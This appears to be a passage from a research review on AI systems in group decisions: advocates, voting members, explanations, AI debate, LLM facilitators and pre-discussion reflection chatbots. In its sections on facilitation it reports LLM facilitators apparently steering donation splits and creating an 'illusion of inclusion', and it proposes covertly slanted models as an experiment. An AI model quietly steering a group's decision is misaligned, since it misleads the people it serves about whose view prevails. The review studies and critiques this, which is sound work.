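Only the interactive version that challenged the recommendation significantly improved accuracy over groups without an advocate. The gain was 0.135 standard deviations (p = 0.047), or about 7 percentage points on a case that half of the groups would otherwise get right. Because four versions were compared, this one result could be due to chance. The versions that challenged the majority had no significant effect.

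The gain also came mainly on cases that resembled the model's training data. Groups did not reliably improve on the kind of defendant missing from that data, where they most needed a warning. The advocate had the model's recommendation but no information about how the model was trained. Chiang and colleagues suggest supplying that information, so the advocate could point out that the model had seen few defendants like the one being judged.

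Groups with the most effective version of the advocate wrote nearly 200 more words than groups without one. They were the most accurate but rated their own performance lowest. They also rated their teammates' information as less useful, at 3.82 out of 5 compared with 4.41 in groups without an advocate. An organiser who relied on a satisfaction survey to choose between versions might well have dropped the most effective one.

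### An AI with a vote

In *Competent but Rigid*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2023) gave an AI the same formal power as the human members. Twenty English teachers from Chinese schools and universities worked in pairs, and each pair formed a committee with the AI to rank three pupils' essays. All three members prepared a ranking during 15 minutes of silent reading and presented it. They then questioned one another for 15 minutes and voted.

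A neural network produced the AI's scores and its reasons for them. A hidden operator decided when the AI would ask or answer a question. The operator could choose only from a fixed set of actions, to keep the AI's behaviour close to what the technology of the time allowed. In trial runs, people had found the AI aggressive because it stated its conclusions without qualification, so the researchers made it sound uncertain whenever the network had low confidence in a score.

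The teachers valued the AI's contribution and thought it could make the result more objective and fair. But it remained a secondary member of the group because it could not respond to their arguments or follow the discussion as it developed. Its vote could still decide the result. Whenever the two teachers backed different essays for first place and the AI had chosen one of them, that essay won.

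The study had ten groups and no comparison with committees of three people, so it can't show whether the AI improved the rankings. Its finding about rigidity is also dated, since current language models can respond to an objection and change their assessment. The teachers disagreed about how far an AI should take part as an equal, and an AI that converses better doesn't resolve that disagreement.

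### When an explanation can help

Giving reasons with AI advice may not help groups handle it better. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) cites a review of 106 experiments on AI-assisted decisions that found no significant improvement from explanations. The paper offers a way to work out beforehand whether an explanation could make any difference.

Let X be the facts in a case file, Ŷ the model's prediction, and Z an explanation computed from the two. Let R be the best average result that an ideal decision-maker could achieve with a given set of information. Guo and colleagues prove that

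R(X, Ŷ, Z) = R(X, Ŷ)

The explanation adds nothing for this ideal reader, because everything in it follows from the facts and the prediction. If the file contains all the facts the model used, the prediction adds nothing either. Explanations of this kind can therefore help only people who fall short of the ideal, by drawing their attention to something they overlooked or misjudged. Someone who hasn't seen the file can also learn new facts from an explanation.

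Suppose a committee considers 100 festivals, of which 60 would succeed. Funding a success is worth 1, funding a failure is worth −1, and a refusal is worth 0. With no information about individual festivals, the best policy is to fund them all, for an average of 0.20 per festival (60 successes minus 40 failures, divided by 100). Now suppose the committee learns from the files that 60 festivals have a signed quote for their stage. Of these, 54 would succeed, while only 6 of the other 40 would. Funding just the festivals with a quote raises the average to 0.48.

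The facts in the files are therefore worth up to 0.28 per festival. If members who read the files on their own already average 0.40, no explanation based on those files can add more than 0.08. An explanation that points to a missing quote helps only if the committee hadn't noticed the quote was missing. To do better than 0.48, the committee needs information from outside the files, such as a member's knowledge that the organiser has abandoned two earlier events.

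Guo and colleagues recommend first measuring how much decisions could improve, then how much of that improvement people already achieve, and only then running a trial with and without the explanation. They applied the first step to a decision about biopsies, using hospital records and chest X-rays. This information could improve the result by about a quarter compared with deciding without it. Four common types of explanation contained much less of this information by themselves, so a doctor would still have to examine the X-ray.

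### What explanations did for people deciding alone

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of an explanation from that of the advice. Its 27 participants answered visual puzzles three times: alone, after seeing the AI's answer, and after seeing an explanation of it. Accuracy rose from 37% to 50% with the answer and was 49% with the explanation, but confidence rose only after the explanation.

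Logic questions from an American law school admission test produced the opposite result. Another 80 people saw AI answers, 40% of which were wrong. Those who saw only the answers got 48.5% of the questions right, while those who also read explanations written by ChatGPT-5 got 72.5%, better than the AI's own 60%. Readers of the explanations corrected just under half of the AI's mistakes (47.5%), compared with 27.5% for those who saw only its answers. The results probably differ between the tasks because people can check a verbal argument against the question line by line, but find it hard to check a description of a visual pattern.

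An explanation can also describe the model's general record instead of its reasons for a particular recommendation. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, had 48 people without professional experience make parole decisions alone, with AI recommendations, and with recommendations plus a chart of the model's ethnic bias. The researchers paired the same criminal histories with Black and White men and women, so neither race nor sex helped predict who would reoffend.

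People showed less ethnic and sex bias with the charts than when they decided alone. But this comparison includes the effect of the recommendations, which the researchers had balanced to avoid bias. Compared with the recommendations alone, the charts improved fairness only marginally.

The bias figures in the charts also came from a random number generator, not a real model, so the charts probably couldn't help anyone pick out the wrong recommendations. They may have worked as a reminder to watch for bias, which would explain why charts about ethnicity reduced bias between the sexes. If so, a plain written warning might work just as well. A chart based on a model that really was harsher on one group could help more, because it would show people which recommendations to doubt.

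### Arguing with the model about each factor

An ordinary explanation leaves people to accept or reject the whole recommendation, even if they agree with only some of the reasons. In *Towards Human-AI Deliberation*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2024) present Deliberative AI, a system that lets a person compare their assessment of each factor with the model's. They tested it on graduate admissions, with factors such as grades, test scores and recommendation letters.

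1. The person estimates how much each factor raises or lowers the applicant's chances. The system shows the model's own estimates, calculated with a standard method that divides a prediction among the factors behind it. For example, the person may think that an applicant's grades lower the chances by 5 points, while the model has them raising the chances by 13.
2. The system points out where the estimates agree and differ.
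3. They discuss the differences. A language model conducts the conversation, drawing on patterns in the data that the prediction model learned from.
4. Both can update. The language model scores the person's argument on nine criteria, including evidence, logic and relevance. The system uses this score and the prediction model's uncertainty to decide how far to change its estimate.

The 2024 draft of *Towards Human-AI Deliberation* takes its design rules from the Discourse Quality Index, a scheme for scoring parliamentary debates. Its system used GPT-3.5, so a version built on a current language model would probably converse much better.

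The participants were online workers who had been admitted to at least one graduate programme. They judged invented applicants modelled on published statistics from an American university. Those who used Deliberative AI made more accurate decisions than those who saw ordinary explanations and were better at telling when to rely on the model.

The researchers deliberately chose difficult applicants. The model was right about 80% of the time on its full test set but only about half the time on these cases. Always following it would therefore be no better than tossing a coin, which makes the study a good test of whether people can tell good advice from bad. In everyday use, however, most of the recommendations would be right, and a persuasive user might get the model to change a correct one. The scoring could also reward people who write well over people who know more.

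Admissions committees usually have several members, but this experiment paired one person with one model. A committee would first have to decide whether its members give separate estimates or a joint one. If members disagree about the grades, their average estimate could match the model's and hide the disagreement that the system is supposed to bring out.

### Two advisers who disagree

A group could also hear opposing advice. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) reports experiments in which two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite statements about little-known science and technology. One debate was about whether American policy in the 1970s had restricted an existing market for supersonic flights or only supported early research. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words. The 507 human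 participants chose which statement they believed, both before and after the debate.

For people judging alone, accuracy rose from 41% to 58% after a debate (p = 0.028). When a single AI adviser argued for one statement, which could be the wrong one, accuracy went from 51% to 49%. The people who saw a debate started lower, so they finished only 9 points ahead despite improving by 17. Carro and colleagues also say that the benefit carried over to related questions, but that rise, from 51% to 58%, is not statistically significant (p = 1.0).

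They then tried several ways for judges to decide together, including voting, discussion, and a hybrid in which people and language models deliberated together. Among the methods with several judges, weighted voting, which counts some votes more than others, gave the highest human accuracy, which rose from 46% to 65%.

When panels of similar judges discussed a case, those in a minority with the right answer gave it up more often than those in a minority with the wrong answer corrected it, even when the judges who were right had been more confident. In diverse panels the pattern was reversed. A committee with similar members therefore has good reason to record everyone's answer before discussion starts, to see whether members later gave way to an argument or just to the majority.

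Language models were less reliable judges. Debate improved GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, though this fall could be due to chance (p = 0.068). Adding more AI judges didn't significantly help. A committee therefore can't rely on another model to judge the debate.

### Explanations that people read together

Most research on explanations of AI has studied one reader at a time, and Schmude and colleagues say that researchers have only begun to consider how explanations should work for groups. In their study, 43 people, individually or in groups, examined explanations of an algorithm for scoring job seekers that Austria's public employment agency never put into live use. Participants could choose from 36 questions with answers, covering the data, the technical details, how the agency would use the system, and its wider context. Two of the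 groups consisted of people whom such a system would score. Individual readers studied the explanations in more depth than the groups did.

Time may explain part of the difference in depth. Individual sessions lasted an hour, while groups of three to five people had 90 to 120 minutes. In a group of four, members had an average of at most 30 minutes each to speak.

Participants in the study also had a different task from those in the experiments on reoffending. They decided whether an employment office should use the algorithm at all. No later outcome can prove that decision right or wrong, so the results can't show whether reading explanations together reduces over-reliance.

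Discussion without an explanation doesn't seem to teach people much about a model. At the end of their 2023 experiment, Chiang and colleagues asked participants which facts had most influenced the model's predictions. The correlation between their answers and the facts' actual influence averaged only 0.05 for individuals and 0.10 for group members, a difference that could easily be chance.

If group members read an explanation alone before discussing it, they might study it closely and still benefit from each other's views. Lee and colleagues used this order when groups divided food with Spliddit, but the explanation was about a division of goods, not a prediction that could be wrong. Nobody seems to have tested this order with AI advice, or compared how many mistakes groups make when they receive a recommendation with and without an explanation.

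## Language models that facilitate the discussion

A facilitator runs a meeting without taking sides. They invite quiet members to speak, summarise the discussion, keep time and sometimes suggest a compromise. Trained facilitators cost too much for most committees, so several research teams have used language models instead. The model doesn't recommend a decision, but it can still influence one through which views it repeats and when it announces that the group agrees.

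### Deciding when to speak

A chatbot with one user can reply to every message. In a group, it would keep interrupting people who are talking to each other. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, handled this in two steps, both using OpenAI's GPT-5:

1. After each new message, the model scores three possible interventions from 0 to 100 for how much they would help. It can summarise the discussion, encourage a quiet member, or act as devil's advocate if people seem to be agreeing too fast.
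2. If the highest score is above 70, the model writes a message of that kind. The program discards it if somebody has posted in the meantime, and starts again.

In the experiment, 138 groups of three had to pick the best of three job candidates. Each candidate had ten attributes, of which every member saw the same four, plus two that nobody else saw. Psychologists call this a *hidden profile*, because the group can identify the best candidate only by pooling what its members know. Groups often fail because they mostly discuss what everyone already knows.

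The model had no access to the attributes, so it could help only with the discussion. Without it, 15 of 46 groups (32.6%) agreed unanimously on the best candidate, compared with 26 of 46 (56.5%) when it wrote to the whole group and the same number when it messaged each member privately. Groups in which everyone saw the model's messages also revealed more of the six privately held facts about the best candidate, 2.3 on average instead of 1.7. Participants preferred the shared messages, and one participant disliked that the private version gave every member different responses.

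Part of the gain may come from easier agreement rather than better judgement. A choice counted as correct only if it was unanimous, so a group failed even when two of its three members chose the best candidate. The odds of a unanimous vote were four to five times as high with the model. Comparing how often the majority was right would separate the two effects.

*Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) reports a less encouraging result from an earlier experiment, in which 281 groups of five each had to choose a city for a sporting event. GPT-4o, an older model, facilitated some of the groups by posting every 90 seconds. Those groups shared more information, mainly because their least active members contributed more, but they didn't choose the right city significantly more often. Groups with an untrained human facilitator did no better.

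GPT-5 is a stronger model, and Córdova and colleagues timed its messages more flexibly, but their hiring task was also easier than the city task. Members' information favoured different candidates, which gave them a reason to compare what they knew, whereas in the city task every member's own information favoured the same wrong city. The two experiments therefore can't show how much the better model and timing contributed.

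### Instructions as a hidden objective

Researchers can check a facilitator's effect on a decision if the decision has a right answer. Dividing money has no right answer, so much depends on what the facilitator is told to aim for. Its instructions work like an objective that group members usually don't see.

Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, studied this with 879 people and $7,200 of real donations. Groups of three went through three rounds, with three different charities in each:

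1. Each member privately divided a budget among the three charities.
2. The group discussed the division by text for five minutes.
3. Each member privately divided the budget again, and the average became the group's decision.

Groups that agreed more closely had more influence on the final donations, so members had a reason to agree even without a facilitator.

Study 1 (204 people) compared three fast models from late 2025: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 mini. Each group had a different model in each round. All three models received the same short instruction to help the group explore how to split the donation and move towards consensus on exact percentages.

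Study 2 (675 people) used only Gemini and compared two facilitation strategies against having no facilitator. The *summarising* facilitator recapped views, pointed out shared themes and tensions, and suggested next steps. It had instructions not to propose a split or add arguments. The *principles-based* facilitator looked for six problems, including uneven participation, drifting off topic and agreement without reasons. It was supposed to speak only when it found one, for example to invite a quiet member to contribute.

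The second set of instructions has conflicting aims, because the model had to help the group reach consensus but also question consensus that came too quickly. It flagged hasty or unexplained agreement 636 times and uneven participation 277 times. Asking people to justify their agreement this often may well slow the group in reaching consensus.

| Study 2, average per round | No facilitator | Summarising | Principles-based |
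| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rise in consensus score (scale of 0–100) | 28.9 | 31.8 | 26.4 |
| Messages from the three members | 15.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| Inequality (variance in messages per member) | 2.22 | 2.39 | 2.14 |
| "I felt heard and understood" (1–5) | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Satisfaction with the outcome (1–5) | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

The consensus score measures how closely the members' divisions match. Neither strategy improved it significantly, but there was little room for improvement, since the median group without a facilitator ended in complete agreement. A group with a real conflict might have gained more.

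In study 1, the models did most of the writing. GPT-5 mini wrote an average of 579 words per round, while the three people together wrote about 100. Participants still preferred GPT-5 mini and Gemini to Haiku, which wrote less than half as much as either.

### How the money moved

Parisi and colleagues checked for steering by comparing each charity's average share in the members' final divisions between rounds with and without a facilitator. The Global Fund for Women received 5.5 percentage points less with the principles-based facilitator and 3.8 points less with the summarising one. The larger drop, which the consensus scores alone do not show, is about a sixth of the 33% average share in a round of three charities.

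The transcripts suggest how this could happen. In one group from study 1, a member proposed giving two animal charities 40% each and an orphans' charity 20%. Another had chosen to split the money equally between the animal charities, but offered to change. Gemini restated both proposals and then asked three times whether people were comfortable with the equal split, which they accepted. The members might have chosen it anyway, since all three preferred the animal charities. Gemini also did ask whether anyone wanted to argue for giving the orphans' charity a small share.

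GPT-5 mini influenced another group more directly. It opened the discussion by proposing three splits, and two of the three members later picked one of them. The researchers had asked it only to help the group reach consensus on exact percentages, and offering a few options is an efficient way to do that.

The statistical evidence for steering is weaker than these examples may suggest. The analysis was exploratory and covered nine charities under two strategies. The reported p-value for the Global Fund for Women is below 0.001, so testing many charities is unlikely to explain the result by itself. But the analysis compared final divisions instead of changes from the first ones. If the groups that discussed this charity with a facilitator already liked it less at the start, the difference would look like steering. Members of a group that has just agreed also give nearly identical answers,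 and if the test treated those answers as independent, the p-value is too low.

If the effect is real, telling a facilitator not to suggest a split doesn't make it neutral. Any summary leaves things out, and a number that appears in it can look like the group's own position. Parisi and colleagues found larger shifts for charities on which people's allocations varied more, where a repeated number could have more influence.

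### Feeling included

Participants preferred having a facilitator (p < 0.001), and those who cared most about the allocations were the least likely to prefer going without. The most common reason, given 196 times across the two strategies, was that the facilitator had made sure everyone was heard. But with a facilitator, messages were no more evenly distributed among members, and people's ratings of feeling heard, collected right after each round, were no higher.

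Parisi and colleagues call this an "illusion of inclusion". Message counts can't fully support that label, because a quiet member may have gained influence if a summary included their point. The ratings are stronger evidence because they come from the same people who later praised the facilitator for including everyone.

Parisi and colleagues also write that participants trusted the process more under the conditions that shifted the money. But their published survey has no question about trust, and participants were equally satisfied with the outcome in all three conditions, so the finding is about preference. It is still a reason for caution, because a committee that chose its facilitator by popularity would learn nothing about where the money went.

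### Moderating by fixed rules

One way to limit this influence is to give the software less discretion. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) describes a Stanford University platform that more than 30,000 people used between 2018 and 2025. It runs video discussions, ideally with 8 to 15 people, and has no facilitator character.

- One person speaks at a time, normally for up to 45 seconds, and the others join a queue that everyone can see. An urgent interruption can last 15 seconds.
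- Someone who has said nothing for about three minutes gets a private prompt. Some prompts mention the argument that the group has discussed least, from a list that the organisers checked beforehand.
- Any member can start a poll on moving to the next topic. The group moves on if more than half of those who answer agree, with at least two votes in favour. For most topics, the software ends the discussion at 120% of the planned time.
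- Software flags possible abuse, and a human supervisor decides what to do.

The platform never summarises, proposes a compromise or prompts members to reach consensus, so it can't turn one member's number into the group's. It influences content mainly through the organisers' list of arguments, which every participant can read. When the developers tested a queue that shared speaking time slightly more evenly but was harder to follow, people preferred the simpler queue.

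Gelauff and colleagues report on a trial in Finland that randomly assigned people to meet in person with a human moderator, by ordinary video call with a human moderator, or on the platform without one. Opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three groups. An audio-only trial in Nepal mostly confirmed this. Fixed rules therefore seem able to replace a human moderator when people only have to exchange views. Groups that must reach a decision, such as a committee that has one evening to agree on a budget, may need more help.

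*LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) gives software a larger role in the content of the discussion, using a language model bot to find arguments that nobody has raised and add them. This broadened the range of arguments even when people knew the bot was an AI. But the model chooses which missing arguments to add, whereas the Stanford platform draws on a list that people have already checked.

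### Reflection before the discussion

A model can also help people prepare for a discussion without taking part in it. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,173 people in 391 groups of three. Each group discussed one of three American policies: work requirements for Medicaid (public health cover for people on low incomes), live facial recognition by police, or an end to federal funding for public broadcasters.

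Everyone read a short factual introduction and rated their support for the policy from 1 to 7. They then spent seven minutes on one of three activities:

- In 128 groups, each member talked privately with a chatbot built on Gemma 4, an open model from Google. It asked what their view rested on, what they knew and what they were only assuming, and how an opponent might reason. Its instructions forbade it to argue for either side or to praise or criticise the person's position.
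- In 132 groups, members answered the same questions alone in writing.
- In 131 groups, they watched an unrelated video.

The groups then discussed the policy by text for ten minutes without any AI. Li and colleagues scored each relevant message with an adapted Discourse Quality Index and averaged the scores for each group.

Groups that had talked to the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than those that had watched the video, and 0.27 higher than those that had reflected alone in writing. About 62% of the chatbot groups did better than the median video group, compared with the 50% expected if the chatbot had no effect. Reflecting alone made no detectable difference to scores relative to the video, but it left people with slightly more extreme views, perhaps because they had rehearsed their own side.

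The benefit over the video was larger (0.38) in the 303 groups with both supporters and opponents, and close to zero in the 88 groups without both. The estimate for the 88 groups is so imprecise that they may have benefited just as much, though a smaller benefit would make sense, since preparing for objections is of little use when nobody will raise them.

Gemma also did the scoring, so the chatbot may have led people to write in ways that Gemma rates highly. Li and colleagues checked for this in two ways. A second Google model gave groups similar scores, with a correlation of 0.88. Human raters also scored 108 messages, and their totals for the messages they considered relevant had a correlation of 0.70 with Gemma's. Agreement was good on how well people justified their views (0.74) but almost absent on respect for the groups affected (0.05), partly because most messages got the same score.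 The claim that people gave better reasons is therefore better supported than the claim that they became more respectful. The evidence for better reasons would be stronger if human raters had scored all the discussions without knowing which activity each group had done.

### Does earlier help leave less room for steering?

During the seven minutes, 30% of chatbot users changed their rating of the policy, compared with 23% of those who wrote alone and 17% of those who watched the video. By the end of the discussion, people in all three conditions had moved about equally far, by roughly three-quarters of a point, and in the same direction on average. Li and colleagues conclude that the chatbot led people to change their ratings sooner without systematically steering them. The shared direction matters for this conclusion because people can move equally far towards opposite views. However, the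 average could still hide opposite effects on different people.

A neutral question can also contain an argument. One supporter of the Medicaid requirement told the chatbot that health is the greatest source of wealth. The chatbot replied that people may need health to work, and asked how that fitted with expecting them to contribute before they get help. The question exposed a weakness in the supporter's case, and their rating later fell from 5 to 4. But a similar participant who had reflected alone went from 5 to 3, so the question may not have caused the change.

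Preparation has a clear advantage over live facilitation because the model is absent when the group settles on a number, so it can't keep repeating one member's proposal. Members also test their ideas on people who may have reached other conclusions.

However, the conversations are private, so members can't object to slanted questions that others receive, as they could with a live facilitator whose messages everyone sees. If the same model talks to every member with the same slant, the whole group could arrive leaning one way without anyone noticing.

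The Stanford Daily's *HAI’s Digital Economy Lab launches deliberation platform in DC* describes a platform in Washington, D.C. that combines an AI agent that prompts people to reflect with an AI moderator that writes consensus statements and follow-up questions. Pei, Enríquez and colleagues have made the software open source, so outsiders can inspect it. Pei told the newspaper that the final petitions were overwhelmingly positive with an AI moderator, and took this as a sign of higher quality. But a positive petition is not necessarily a good one, and it matters more whether the moderator changed what people asked for.

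No study seems to have compared the risk of steering before a discussion with the risk during it. The charity study measured where the money went, while the groups in the reflection trial had no decision to make. Researchers could combine the designs by giving groups the charity task with AI-guided reflection, a live facilitator, both or neither. They would record how each member divided the money at the start, after the reflection and after the discussion, and compare the changes for each charity.

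Experimenters could also instruct the model to favour one charity slightly, without telling participants until afterwards. They could then measure how much the slant affected donations in each condition, and survey participants on whether they had noticed it. Reflection would be the safer choice if the later discussion removed most of its slant while the live facilitator's slant affected the final division.
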